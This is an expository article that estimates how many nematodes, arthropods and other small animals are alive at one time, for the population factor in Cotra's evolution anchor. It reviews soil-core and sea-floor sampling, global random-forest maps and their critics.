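# Estimating how many nematodes, insects and other small animals have lived at one time, from today back to the Cambrian

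## Why the evolution tally needs a count of small animals

Most animals are very small. Nematodes, or roundworms, outnumber every other group of animals. They live in soil, in the sea floor and inside other organisms, and most of the free-living ones are about a millimetre long or less. Mites, springtails (tiny wingless relatives of insects), insects and small crustaceans are also very numerous. Biologists estimate the standing population of such animals, meaning the number alive at one moment, by counting them in samples of soil, mud or water and scaling the results up to continents and oceans. There are no such samples for the distant past, so populations over the last 540 million years have to be inferred from fossils, the chemistry of rocks and how much food the land and sea could produce.

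One method of forecasting artificial intelligence depends on such a figure.

### Cotra's calculation

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, tried to estimate how much computation it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She compared this unknown amount with several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor sets it equal to all the computation that animal nervous systems have done since the first neurons. The reasoning is that natural selection produced human intelligence with that much computation, and engineers' search methods might be about as efficient.

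Cotra measured computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that computers perform. Her formula has three factors:

total FLOP = seconds since the first neurons × animals alive at one time × FLOP per second for each animal

For the time she took about 600 million years, the age that the online database TimeTree gives for the split between animals and other complex life, and wrote it as 10^16 seconds. For the population she took 10^21. For each animal she took 10^4 FLOP/s, a guess for a nematode, noting that the laboratory worm *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses (the junctions between nerve cells). The product is

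10^16 × 10^21 × 10^4 = 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra meant these numbers as orders of magnitude, and she rounds them loosely. Six hundred million years is about 1.9 × 10^16 seconds, which would give 1.9 × 10^41 FLOP, and in the same passage she writes of "~1 billion years" of evolution. A few pages later she uses 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s for all animals together, rather than the formula's 10^25.

Because the three factors are multiplied, a tenfold error in the population changes the total tenfold. A population of 10^20 gives 10^40 FLOP, and a population of 10^22 gives 10^42. A tenfold error is small compared with Cotra's other uncertainty, since the distribution she used for training compute had a standard deviation of about five orders of magnitude. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report*, raised the concern that a rerun of evolution would also have to compute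 the surroundings that neurons respond to, and he could not bound how much compute that would take.

Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent, and Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, wrote in February 2026 that her central forecast of the 2050s no longer seems plausible, mainly because she underestimated progress in algorithms. He also found that her model gives almost the same dates with a single anchor based on the human brain, which leaves the evolution anchor as little more than a rough upper limit. (Alexander puts the anchor at 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10^41.)

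### Where the 10^21 comes from

Cotra based her population figure of 10^21 on a table from Brian Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering. The table gives a range of 10^20 to 10^22 nematodes, and her figure is the midpoint on a logarithmic scale.

Tomasik, who writes about the suffering of wild animals, calls the table his "own amateur estimates". He multiplies a density of 10^5 to 10^8 nematodes per square metre by 10^14 square metres, roughly the area of biologically productive land, to get 10^19 to 10^22 nematodes in soil. He assumes the sea holds a comparable number, without calculating it separately. The top of the soil range depends on the density of 10^8, but Tomasik also reports that his sources generally put soil densities between 10^5 and 10^7. A maximum density of 10^7 would give at most 10^21 nematodes in soil.

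Other estimates give some support to the middle of the range. Tomasik reproduces a table from Bar-On, Phillips and Milo (2018), a survey of the mass and numbers of all the main groups of living things, which also gives about 10^21 nematodes. He also cites a later census of surface soils that gives 4.4 × 10^20. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, has published a figure of 10^22, but without a citation. So 10^21 is a fair central guess for today, half of it based on soil densities and half on an assumption about the sea.

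Tomasik's table describes only the present, but Cotra needed an average over 600 million years. She reasoned that human numbers have grown enormously, but that probably "the population of animals with tiny nervous systems has stayed similar". She offered no fossil or geological evidence for this. She wrote of her inputs to the evolution anchor in general, "I have not investigated these estimates very thoroughly".

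The assumption carries a good deal of weight. If N(t) is the standing population at time t, and each animal performs c FLOP/s, the true total is

c × ∫ N(t) dt = c × N̄ × T,

where T is the length of the period and N̄ is the time-averaged population. Today's count can replace N̄ only if past populations were, on average, about as large as today's.

### Standing numbers and births

The total for the whole of evolution uses the number of animals alive at one moment, not the much larger number ever born, because the formula's first factor already accounts for the passage of time. Using a count of births would include time twice.

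Suppose two species of worm have identical nervous systems, each running at 10^4 FLOP/s, and each species always has one million members. Worms of the first species live for a month and worms of the second live for a year, so the first has twelve million births a year and the second has one million. Each species performs 10^6 × 10^4 = 10^10 FLOP/s, or about 3 × 10^17 FLOP over a year. The first species has twelve times as many births but does the same amount of computation, because each of its worms computes for a twelfth of the time.

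In a steady population, the number of animals alive at one time equals births per year multiplied by average lifespan in years, so it can be calculated from a count of births if the average lifespan is known. This would work poorly for nematodes because their lifespans vary so widely. *How many neurons are there?* (Ray, 2017) cites lifespans from 3 days to 15 years, a range of about 1,800 to one, and for this reason counts "neuron-years", in which one neuron alive for one year counts once, whichever animal it belongs to.

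Records of farm animals show the same relation. The United States slaughtered about 9.2 billion meat chickens in 2010. Tomasik calculates that if each lived for six weeks, only about 1.1 billion were alive at any one time.

Births are the right count if the question is instead how many individuals natural selection had to choose among. The computer scientist Eric Baum was considering that question in 2004 when he estimated that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever existed. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cites the passage. Baum's range spans ten orders of magnitude, while Tomasik's range for nematodes spans two.

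### Heads and neurons

Nematodes dominate any count of heads. They matter much less once each animal counts in proportion to its nervous system. *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a figure of that size seems typical: BioNumbers' *Number of neurons in the central nervous system of small free-living metazoans* has fewer than 300 for nematodes and rotifers. A fruit fly has several hundred times as many. Ray combined such figures with rough population estimates for the main groups:

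| Group | Alive at one time | Neurons in one animal | Neurons in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nematodes | 4 × 10^20 to 2.5 × 10^21 | 302 | 1.2 × 10^23 to 7.7 × 10^23 |
| Land arthropods | about 10^19 | 5,800 (springtail) to 2 × 10^5 (fruit fly) | 1 × 10^23 to 2 × 10^23 |
| Fish | up to 2.8 × 10^16 | 5 × 10^6 (zebrafish) | 4 × 10^22 to 1.4 × 10^23 |
| Humans | 7 × 10^9 | 9 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^20 |

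Nematodes outnumber fish by more than ten thousand to one, yet on these figures their total number of neurons is between about the same as that of fish and about eighteen times as many. Several entries are uncertain. Nobody had counted a springtail's neurons, so Ray scaled down the fruit fly's figure by body size. Ray's summary gives a world total of 3 × 10^23 to 10^24 neurons, while the full text gives 1 to 3 × 10^24, and the difference comes largely from the nematodes. The table uses the summary's figures, whose lower end for nematodes follows from 4 × 10^20 worms with 302 neurons each.

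Computation per neuron also varies between species. Cotra's estimate of 10^4 FLOP/s for a nematode comes to about 33 FLOP/s per neuron. Her 10^15 FLOP/s for a human brain comes to more than 10,000 per neuron, since a human neuron has far more synapses. Because of this difference, her total for all living humans, 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, is close to her 10^25 for all nematodes. The human total was much smaller before agriculture, when there were fewer than 10^7 people, according to Shulman and Bostrom. At Cotra's rate, they would have performed less than a thousandth as many FLOP/s as the nematodes. Fish could matter more to the evolution tally, because they have been numerous for hundreds of millions of years. If a fish neuron performed as many FLOP/s as a human one, 10^23 of them would perform about 10^27 FLOP/s, a hundred times Cotra's figure for nematodes. That rate is surely too high for a bristlemouth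 a few centimetres long, but even at a much lower rate, fish could still exceed nematodes.

### A tally that starts from insects

Shulman and Bostrom had made a similar estimate eight years before Cotra, using a different method. They assumed 10^19 insects with 10^5 neurons each, as in a fruit fly, for a total of 10^24 neurons. They then multiplied by ten to allow for copepods (small crustaceans of open water), birds, reptiles, mammals and other animals, without naming nematodes, and reached 10^25.

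They chose 10^5 neurons to err on the high side, and said that most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand. Direct counting has since raised the figure for the fruit fly. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Fruit Flies and Mosquitos Are 'Brainier' Than Most People Suspect* reports about 199,000 brain cells, some 90 percent of them neurons. The makeup of the 10^19 animals matters more. Ray points out that counts of that size come from soil and consist mostly of mites and springtails, and that assuming suitably small brains for these lowers the total from 10^24 to about 10^23.

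Their main result, 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS, is the speed of a computer that could replay a billion years of evolution in one year. To compare it with Cotra's total of 10^41 FLOP, one has to multiply it by the 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year, which gives 3 × 10^38 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP. (The low end looks like a mistake, since their stated inputs multiply to 10^34 FLOPS, or 3 × 10^41 FLOP in total.) Nearly all of the width of the range comes from the computation needed to simulate one neuron, for which they allow anything from a crude model to a detailed electrical one.

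A fairer comparison uses the same computation per neuron for every estimate. At Cotra's 33 FLOP/s per neuron, 10^25 neurons running for 10^16 seconds would perform about 3 × 10^42 FLOP, some thirty times her result. Ray's estimate for the whole history of animals, 10^32 to 7 × 10^32 neuron-years, converts at the same rate to between 10^41 and 7 × 10^41 FLOP. The low figure assumes that the number of neurons has stayed at today's level for the 470 million years since insects appeared, and the high one assumes that it has followed a modelled curve of plant and animal mass since the Cambrian. The choice of animals therefore changes the total by one or two orders of magnitude, about the width of Tomasik's whole range, and a serious tally needs to include arthropods and fish as well as worms.

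Ahuja and Schmidt tried to avoid counting animals in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, a draft from a 2023 mentorship project. They started from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun and converted it to FLOP at the efficiency of a human brain or a whole human body. Their upper limits are 6 × 10^40 and 2 × 10^40, both a little below Cotra's 10^41. But all the sunlight of 600 million years could power about 10^47 FLOP at the efficiency of a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP/s on 20 watts. Their limits can hold only if less than a millionth of that energy reached nervous systems. The fraction may have been that small, since plants capture little of the light and animals eat only part of the plants. But estimating it requires knowing how much animal life the Earth has fed, which is the problem they were trying to avoid.

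### A timeline

A time-averaged population depends on how long each state of the world lasted. The dates below are rounded and given in millions of years before the present. The boundaries between periods and the dates of the five largest mass extinctions follow the standard geological time scale. The dates for the first fish, insects, flying insects and land vertebrates are Ray's, and other authors put some of them earlier or later.

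| Million years ago | Event |
|---|---|
| 600 | Start of Cotra's tally |
| 540 | Cambrian begins, and with it the Phanerozoic, the age of abundant animal fossils |
| 500 | First fish |
| 485 | Ordovician begins |
| 470 | First insects |
| 445 | End-Ordovician mass extinction; the Silurian follows |
| 420 | Devonian begins |
| 375 | First land vertebrates |
| 372 | Late Devonian mass extinction |
| 360 | Carboniferous begins |
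| 324 | Insect flight |
| 300 | Permian begins |
| 252 | End-Permian mass extinction, the largest; the Triassic follows |
| 201 | End-Triassic mass extinction; the Jurassic follows |
| 145 | Cretaceous begins |
| 66 | End-Cretaceous mass extinction; the Cenozoic era, which includes the present, follows |

The Cenozoic makes up only about 12 percent of the Phanerozoic, and more than half of the eon had passed by the end of the Permian. By Ray's dates, there were no insects for roughly the first 70 million years of the eon.

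## Counting nematodes in soil

Estimates of the world's soil nematodes start with soil cores, collected by pushing a metal tube into the ground. Nematodes gather around roots and decaying matter, so two cores taken a metre apart can hold very different numbers. Fieldworkers usually mix several cores from the same plot so that the sample reflects this variation.

The figure of 4.4 × 10^20 soil nematodes that Tomasik cites comes from *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (2019). Van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues gathered 6,759 soil samples from published studies and unpublished records, covering every continent, and scaled the counts up to the whole land surface. Errors can enter at each step between the soil core and the global total.

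### From a core to a count

Most soil nematodes are transparent and too small to pick out by eye, so a laboratory first has to separate them from the soil. The most common method in the pooled data is the Baermann funnel, according to *A global database of soil nematode abundance and functional group composition* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues, 2020), which presents the data. A technician lays the soil on a tissue or fine mesh at the top of a funnel full of water, with the stem clamped shut. Worms wriggle through the mesh, sink, and collect in the stem. After one to three days, the technician opens the clamp and draws them off. The method is cheap and gives a clean sample, but dormant and sluggish worms stay behind in the soil.

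Elutriation uses a rising current of water to carry the worms upward while sand and other heavy grains sink. Fine sieves then catch the worms. This method handles larger amounts of soil, but the smallest juveniles can slip through the sieves and the largest worms can sink with the sand. Many laboratories finish with a filter in a dish of water, which the worms have to crawl through, so the inactive ones are lost here too.

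In sugar flotation, a centrifuge spins the soil in a sugar solution denser than worms but less dense than mineral grains, so the worms float and the grains sink. This extracts motionless worms as well as active ones, but the strong solution draws water out of their bodies and can damage them. In peaty soils, a lot of plant debris also floats up and hides the worms.

Extraction efficiency, the share of nematodes in a sample that a method recovers, varies with the method, the soil and the species. Van den Hoogen and colleagues note that it can fall below 50 percent, but they did not correct for this loss when they calculated the global total.

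Someone then counts the worms under a microscope and sorts them by their mouthparts into those that eat bacteria, fungi, plants, other animals or a mixture. If the sample contains many worms, they usually count those in a measured fraction of the water and multiply to estimate the total. DNA methods would be faster, but they cannot reliably tell living animals from dead ones, and they give relative rather than absolute numbers. The laboratory then dries a portion of the same soil to find its water content, so that it can report the number of worms per 100 g of dry soil.

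### From grams to square metres

A global total needs worms per square metre. The conversion uses bulk density, the mass of dry soil in a cubic metre of ground:

worms per m² = worms per 100 g × 10 × bulk density in kg/m³ × depth in m

The factor of 10 converts a count per 100 g into a count per kilogram. Van den Hoogen and colleagues used a depth of 15 cm, or less where bedrock lies nearer the surface. With 2,000 nematodes per 100 g and a bulk density of 1,000 kg/m³, there are 20,000 nematodes in a kilogram of soil, 20 million in a cubic metre, and 3 million in the top 15 cm under each square metre.

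Bulk density can change the ranking of two sites. A peat soil might hold 8,000 worms per 100 g, four times as many as in the first example, but have a bulk density of only 200 kg/m³. That gives 2.4 million worms per square metre, fewer than in the first example. The global calculation takes its bulk densities from SoilGrids, a worldwide soil map produced by a model, so errors in the map cause errors in the count.

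### Scaling up to the whole land surface

Nematode counts vary enormously between samples. The table gives counts for some of the main biomes (large regions with a characteristic climate and vegetation). They come from the 2020 version of the database, which adds 66 samples from Ireland to the original.

| Biome | Samples | Median per 100 g dry soil | Mean per 100 g dry soil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tundra | 148 | 2,695 | 7,298 |
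| Boreal forest | 669 | 2,016 | 3,959 |
| Temperate broadleaf forest | 2,175 | 2,120 | 4,465 |
| Temperate grassland | 627 | 565 | 945 |
| Tropical moist forest | 968 | 601 | 914 |
| Tropical grassland | 272 | 657 | 863 |
| Desert | 361 | 44 | 193 |
| All samples | 6,825 | 857 | 2,653 |

The overall mean is three times the median because a minority of samples contain very many nematodes. The estimated total is calculated from the mean, so it depends heavily on those samples.

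To estimate nematode numbers between sampling sites, van den Hoogen and colleagues divided the land into squares about one kilometre wide and averaged all samples within each square. After they set aside 39 squares in Antarctica, 1,876 sampled squares remained for the model. The figure of 1,933 squares, which is also cited, comes from the 2020 database. For every square on land, they had 73 layers of environmental data, including temperature, rainfall, soil acidity, soil carbon, vegetation, slope and human population.

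They then tried 405 versions of several statistical models and chose a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts places by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the soil is more acidic than a certain value, and predicts the average count of the sampled places in the same group. Averaging observed counts tends to flatten extremes, and this forest did predict somewhat too many nematodes in poor soils and too few in rich ones.

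The team chose among the 405 versions by tenfold cross-validation. They split the squares at random into ten parts, trained each version on nine, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had predicted every part. The best version had an R² of 0.43, meaning it accounted for 43 percent of the variation among squares it had not been trained on. The paper also gives an R² of 0.86, but that compares the final predictions with all the observed counts, including those used to build the model.

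An R² of 0.43 is poor for predicting a particular field, but it is less of a problem for a global sum, where overestimates in some squares cancel underestimates in others. The team used a bootstrap to see how much the predictions depended on the particular samples. They redrew the samples at random within each biome 100 times and predicted all 209 million squares again each time.

The total came to 4.4 ± 0.64 × 10^20 nematodes, with a fresh mass of about 0.3 Gt (300 million tonnes). Sub-Arctic soils, meaning tundra and boreal forest, hold 38 percent of them, temperate soils 24 percent and tropical soils 21 percent. The number of nematodes seems to depend more on how much organic matter the soil contains than on climate itself. Cold, wet ground accumulates carbon because dead plants decay slowly there, but warm peatlands in the Peruvian Amazon also have many nematodes. Still, because sub-Arctic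 soils hold such a large share, today's total may be a poor guide to warmer periods.

### Checking the total

The land not covered by ice is about 134 million km², or 1.34 × 10^14 m². Dividing gives the mean density:

4.4 × 10^20 ÷ 1.34 × 10^14 ≈ 3.3 × 10^6 nematodes per m²

That is about 330 under each square centimetre, or 3.3 million per square metre, which is within the map's scale of 110,000 to 27 million per square metre.

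The order of magnitude of the total clearly does not depend on the random forest, since a cruder calculation without it gives a similar result. If the soil on all land had the samples' mean count of 2,653 per 100 g and a bulk density of 1,000 kg/m³, there would be 4 million worms per square metre and 5.3 × 10^20 in all. Using the median count instead gives 1.7 × 10^20. Neither figure is a proper estimate, because the samples do not represent the land evenly.

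The mean mass of a worm follows from the total mass, about 3.02 × 10^14 g:

3.02 × 10^14 g ÷ 4.4 × 10^20 ≈ 7 × 10^-7 g, or 0.7 micrograms

Nematologists estimate a worm's mass in micrograms by multiplying its length by the square of its width, both in micrometres, and dividing by 1.6 million. By that formula, a worm 0.7 mm long and 0.04 mm wide weighs 0.7 micrograms, which is reasonable for a mixture of adults and juveniles. Van den Hoogen and colleagues assumed that 70 percent were juveniles. Average masses for the feeding groups range from about 0.15 micrograms for fungus-eaters to 2.5 for omnivores. The team calculated the total mass by multiplying the number of worms by typical body masses, so dividing that total by the number of worms can show whether the body masses were sensible but not whether the number is correct.

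Respiration gives a better upper limit. Van den Hoogen and colleagues calculate that soil nematodes breathe out about 0.11 Gt of carbon per month in the growing season, or about 2.2 percent of the carbon that soils release. If there were 10^22 soil nematodes, the top of Tomasik's range, with the same size and activity, they would produce about half of all the carbon that soils release. That would leave far too little for plant roots, bacteria and fungi. The respiration rates are rough, and dormant worms would breathe out much less, but a soil population near 10^22 looks very unlikely.

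### Density times area

Before anyone had mapped soil nematodes globally, people usually estimated their number by multiplying a typical density by an area, as Tomasik did on Reducing Suffering. He rounded an estimate of 87 million km² of reasonably productive land up to 10^14 m², so his method treats deserts and ice as empty.

For densities, Tomasik reproduces a chart from Petersen and Luxton's 1982 literature review. They collected mean densities of soil nematodes from earlier studies and counted how many fell into each density class. Each site or habitat appears only once, sometimes as an average over several years, so a heavily studied site does not dominate the chart.

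On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of Tomasik's density range, 10^5 to 10^8, is about 3.2 million per square metre, and multiplying by his area gives 3.2 × 10^20. This is close to the later result partly by luck, because the midpoint of the narrower range that most of his sources support, 10^5 to 10^7, would give only 10^20. For data this lopsided, the mean is also higher than the logarithmic midpoint.

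The old surveys are biased in both directions. Ecologists seldom study barren places, as Gaston and colleagues noted about bird counts, and this raises typical density estimates. But nematode specialists long concentrated on the species that damage crops. According to the review *Plant signals differentially affect rhizosphere nematode populations*, they often discarded the free-living species or left them out. Van den Hoogen and colleagues reduced this second bias by accepting only samples that represented all the feeding groups.

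The two methods give totals of the same order of magnitude, but they are not fully independent because both rely on soil cores and the same extraction techniques. If funnels and sieves lose half the nematodes, both totals are too low by a factor of two.

### What the 15 percent leaves out

The margin of ±0.64 × 10^20, about 15 percent of the total, reflects how much the model's predictions change with the choice of samples. It does not account for errors that affect most samples in the same direction, because redrawing the samples reproduces those errors.

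Extraction losses are one such error. If extraction recovers 50 percent of the nematodes, the true number is twice the reported one, and if it recovers 80 percent, the true number is 25 percent higher.

The map covers only the top 15 cm of soil. Nematodes also live deeper, though usually at lower densities, as roots and organic matter thin out. The map also leaves out the layer of dead leaves on top of the soil. Van den Hoogen and colleagues warn that this leads to an underestimate in tropical regions, where the litter can hold many nematodes.

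The season of sampling probably biases the estimate in the opposite direction. The map gives a single density for each square, whatever the month of sampling. Few people take cores from frozen ground, so the northern counts probably come mostly from warmer months. If populations fall in winter, the yearly average is lower than the map suggests.

The samples are spread unevenly, which could make the total too high or too low. Tundra and boreal forest supply only 12 percent of the samples in the 2020 database but 38 percent of the estimated nematodes. Van den Hoogen and colleagues found that the mean for a region becomes reliable only with more than about 400 samples. Tundra has 148, and its mean is nearly three times its median. Still, if the true sub-Arctic number were half the estimate of about 1.7 × 10^20, the world total would fall only to 3.6 × 10^20, and if it were double, the total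 would rise only to 6.1 × 10^20.

Some land also has conditions unlike those at any sampled site. To identify it, the team reduced the 73 layers to 11 combined variables and plotted each pair, which gave 55 plots. They then drew a boundary around the sampled sites in each plot. Only 62 percent of the land fell inside the boundary in every plot. Most of the rest was in dry regions such as the Sahara and the Arabian Desert.

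The predictions for deserts look doubtful. The lowest value on the map's colour scale, 100 worms per 100 g, is above the median for desert samples, and the model predicts unusually many predatory nematodes in parts of the Sahara. This hardly affects the total, because deserts have so few worms. Even an excess of a million worms per square metre over 25 million km² of dry land would add only 6 percent. The far north is a bigger concern, because the model predicts some of its highest densities in the sub-Arctic. When the team repeated the test for the 2020 database with more variables, northern Canada and northern Russia also fell partly outside the sampled conditions.

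### The dispute over machine-learned maps

Meyer and Pebesma (2022), in *Machine learning-based global maps of ecological variables*, used the nematode data as one of three examples of a wider problem, that the sampling sites were not chosen at random from the world's land. Researchers merged existing data, most of it from Europe and North America and often from small areas where many people had worked. Meyer and Pebesma compared the distance from each sample to the nearest other sample with the distance from points all over the land surface to their nearest sample. With random sampling the two sets of distances would be similar, but in clustered data the samples are much closer to each other than most land is to any sample.

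Because the samples are clustered, when random cross-validation leaves out one square, others from the same cluster usually stay in the training data. The model is then tested on a place close to known ones, so the R² of 0.43 may overstate how well it predicts in remote parts of Siberia or the Congo. *STeMP* (2026), a protocol for documenting such models, describes the same problem in an example map of plant species in South America, where sampling sites were clustered and the high R² from random cross-validation was probably too optimistic.

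Meyer and Pebesma further objected that many of the environmental layers are themselves the output of models. The nematode map uses SoilGrids, which used a modelled climate map, and at each step the mapmakers treated earlier predictions as measurements. Meyer and Pebesma also dispute the maps of local uncertainty, because the spread among a model's repeated predictions does not account for measurement error or the similarity of neighbouring places. They want mapmakers to grey out all land outside the "area of applicability". *The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (2024) describes software that finds this area by scoring how much each place differs from the training samples and excluding any place that differs more than the cases in cross-validation did.

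Hengl, the main author of SoilGrids, and van den Hoogen and Routh, who both helped make the nematode map, replied in a 2022 interview, *Ways forward for Machine Learning to make useful global environmental datasets*. They accepted that clustered data and extrapolation cause problems, but argued that extrapolation is often useful, as it is in climate projections. They would publish every map with one layer for the uncertainty of each prediction and another for the degree of extrapolation. They thought that blanking out the doubtful areas gives users less information.

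They have a point about a global count, because an area left blank counts as zero. Northern Siberia has nematodes, and a poor estimate of how many is better than none. But the proposal does not address the complaint about cross-validation. The 2019 paper had already acknowledged that its accuracy figures "may be optimistically biased", because the team had not set aside any data for an independent test.

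Later work has partly supported the critics. In *Global maps from local data*, Ludwig, Moreno Martínez and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the nematode map and two others and checked where each model was applicable. When they used only the environmental layers that helped with prediction in new places, the models were applicable to more land and not significantly less accurate in well-sampled areas. Even so, the full study, *Assessing and improving the transferability of current global spatial prediction models* (2023), concluded that the available data could not produce reliable global maps without gaps.

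Specialists also disagree on the right test. Meyer and Pebesma cite Wadoux and colleagues, who reject the common alternative of leaving out whole regions at a time. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) proposes another approach, which adapts the test to the area the map has to cover.

Most of this dispute is about whether a map is accurate at a given location. A biased map can still give a reasonable total, and the simple averages above suggest that this one does. The criticism is a good reason to doubt the 15 percent figure, but not a reason to expect the total to be wrong by a factor of ten.

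### A range for soil nematodes today

No revised global total seems to have replaced the 2019 figure. Van den Hoogen, Geisen and Crowther repeated it in a later conference abstract, *Global soil nematode abundance under current and future climate scenarios*. The database still has little data from the tropics. *Developing a database and analysis pipeline for soil nematode abundance* (Braley and Wang, 2024) describes several decades of counts from Hawaii that the global data do not include.

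A defensible range for the number of soil nematodes alive at one time is 2 × 10^20 to 2 × 10^21. The lower end assumes that uneven sampling and season made the map's total twice too high, and that no worms were missed during extraction or in deeper soil. The upper end assumes that extraction recovers only half of the worms, and that deeper soil and leaf litter hold as many as the sampled layer. Together these multiply the published total of 4.4 × 10^20 by four. At that level nematodes would produce roughly a tenth of the carbon that soils release, which is high but not impossible. Since extraction losses and missing layers both make the published total too low, the true number is more likely to be above it than below it, perhaps between 5 × 10^20 and 10^21.

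## Counting small animals on the sea floor and in the water

The sea floor covers about 3.6 × 10^14 square metres, more than two and a half times the area of ice-free land. Nematodes live in its mud from the beach to the deepest trenches, and enough people have counted animals there to check Tomasik's assumption that the sea holds about as many nematodes as the soil.

### Coring and sieving

Most animals in sea-floor mud belong to the meiofauna, which are small enough to pass through a sieve with openings of 0.5 to 1 mm but are caught by one with openings of about 0.03 to 0.06 mm. Nematodes usually make up the great majority. Harpacticoid copepods, tiny crustaceans that live among the grains, are often the second most common group.

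In shallow water, a diver can push a plastic tube into the sediment by hand. In deep water, a ship lowers a corer on a cable, which is harder to do well because the heavy instrument pushes a wave of water ahead of it. This wave can blow away the loose top few centimetres of mud, where most of the animals live, before the tube arrives. The multiple corer avoids most of this problem. The University of Hong Kong's *Overview on Hyperdiversity* describes how its weighted head, with hydraulic damping, takes several undisturbed cores once the instrument has reached the sea bed.

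Researchers then preserve the top few centimetres of each core and usually add Rose Bengal, a dye that turns animal tissue pink, to make the worms easier to see. They wash the mud through a coarse sieve, which removes the larger animals, and a fine one, which catches the meiofauna. Many laboratories also float the animals off the sand in a dense liquid before counting them under a microscope. Unlike the Baermann funnel, this procedure recovers inactive worms. The count also includes some animals that died shortly before coring, because their tissue still takes up the dye.

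The cores are narrow. In a tube with a cross-section of 10 cm², each animal represents 1,000 per square metre, so 250 animals give a density of 250,000 per square metre.

The mesh size of the fine sieve can change the count a good deal. Nematodes are long and thin, many only 20 to 40 micrometres wide, so a worm that meets a 63-micrometre mesh head first slips through. A 32-micrometre mesh keeps many more of the juveniles. Wei, Rowe and colleagues (2010), in *Global Patterns and Predictions of Seafloor Biomass Using Random Forests*, pooled studies whose fine sieves ranged from 20 to 74 micrometres. They argue that differences in sieves and corers matter little compared with water depth. Even if that is true of the pattern across the oceans, losing animals from most samples still makes the total too low. The animals are also smaller in deep water, so the same mesh probably loses a larger share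 of them there.

### Fewer animals in deeper water

No plants grow on the dark sea floor, and most animals there depend on dead plankton and waste sinking from the surface. Bacteria and other animals eat much of this material on the way down, so less food arrives at greater depths. Wei and colleagues fitted a line to 1,148 counts of meiofauna:

log10 (animals per m²) = 5.73 − 0.000125 × depth in metres

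The density of meiofauna is about 540,000 per square metre in the shallowest water and falls by a quarter with each further kilometre of depth, to 170,000 at 4,000 m. Macrofauna, the next size class up, thin out faster, falling to about 17 percent of their shallow-water density over the same 4,000 m, compared with about 32 percent for meiofauna. The average meiofaunal animal is also smaller in deeper water, with its mass falling from about 0.25 micrograms of carbon to 0.13.

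The amount of seafloor life can differ greatly between two places at the same depth, because some surface waters produce much more food than others. Wei and colleagues predicted the most life near the poles, along coasts where nutrient-rich water rises, and under the productive waters of the equator. They predicted the least on the central plains of the major ocean basins.

They made these maps with a random forest of 1,000 trees, the same kind of model that van den Hoogen and colleagues later applied to soil. The model used 39 layers of data on surface production, sinking food, bottom water and depth to predict biomass and numbers for each one-degree square. It accounted for 77 to 88 percent of the variation in numbers, depending on the size class. Depth and satellite measurements of the surface water alone accounted for 76 to 81 percent, which is good evidence that food supply largely controls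 how many animals live on the bottom.

The accuracy is probably overstated, as with the soil map, because the team could use samples from the same expedition both to build a tree and to test it. The deep sea is also very thinly sampled. According to Deep Sea News' *How Many Deep-Sea Nematodes Are There & Why We Many Never Know*, a review of the known deep-sea nematode species had only 473 samples, covering 60 to 70 square metres of sea floor. There are more records of density, because counting nematodes takes less work than identifying their species, but these also cover only a tiny part of the ocean.

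### Adding up the sea floor

The simplest estimate multiplies one density by the whole area. Densities of 10^5 and 10^6 per square metre cover most of what the depth line predicts:

10^5 × 3.6 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^19 animals

10^6 × 3.6 × 10^14 = 3.6 × 10^20 animals

The depth line can narrow this range. According to Wei and colleagues, 5.9 percent of the sea floor is at most 200 m deep and more than 75 percent is deeper than 3,000 m. The table uses one representative depth for each band.

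| Depth band | Area (m²) | Depth used | Animals per m² | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 200 m | 2.1 × 10^13 | 100 m | 520,000 | 1.1 × 10^19 |
| 200 to 3,000 m | 6.9 × 10^13 | 1,600 m | 340,000 | 2.3 × 10^19 |
| Below 3,000 m | 2.7 × 10^14 | 4,500 m | 150,000 | 4.0 × 10^19 |
| Total | 3.6 × 10^14 | | 210,000 on average | 7.4 × 10^19 |

More than half of the animals live below 3,000 m, despite the low density there, because that band is so large.

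This total is probably too low, because a line fitted to the logarithms of densities estimates their geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary mean. If one site has 10,000 animals per square metre and another has 1,000,000, the ordinary mean is 505,000, but averaging the logarithms gives 100,000. The random forest has the same bias because it was trained on the logarithms of the counts.

Ray made a similar calculation from an earlier survey of 128 studies, multiplying the density of animals at each depth by the area of sea floor at that depth. She estimated 9.03 × 10^19 animals, most of them nematodes, or about 250,000 per square metre. Her agreement with the table suggests that the arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't test the sampling methods, because both surveys draw on the same kind of cores and sieves.

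An earlier and cruder estimate by Ray, quoted by Reducing Suffering, gives 2.5 × 10^21 nematodes for the whole world. It starts from older studies that reported "several million" nematodes per square metre on both land and sea floor. Averaged over the Earth's 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, the total is 4.9 million per square metre. Ray's estimate is about 28 times the depth-weighted one because it includes the land, which makes the area 1.4 times larger, and uses a density about twenty times higher.

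Rich coastal mud can hold 5 million nematodes per square metre, but the deep-sea plains cannot feed so many. If the whole sea floor held that many, it would have about 1.8 × 10^21 worms. At 0.13 micrograms of carbon each, they would contain 230 million tonnes of carbon, twice what Wei and colleagues estimate for everything living on the sea floor, including bacteria. The phrase "several million" is also too vague to calculate with. In her later report, Ray used it to get 7.4 × 10^20 nematodes, or only 1.5 million per square metre.

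For her detailed world total, Ray added 2.96 × 10^20 soil nematodes to the sea-floor figure. She based the soil number on only 12 sites, which averaged 9,919 worms per kilogram of dry soil, and doubled the result to allow for worms deeper than 10 cm. The sum, 3.9 × 10^20, is the lower end of her range for all nematodes, and the cruder estimate is the upper end.

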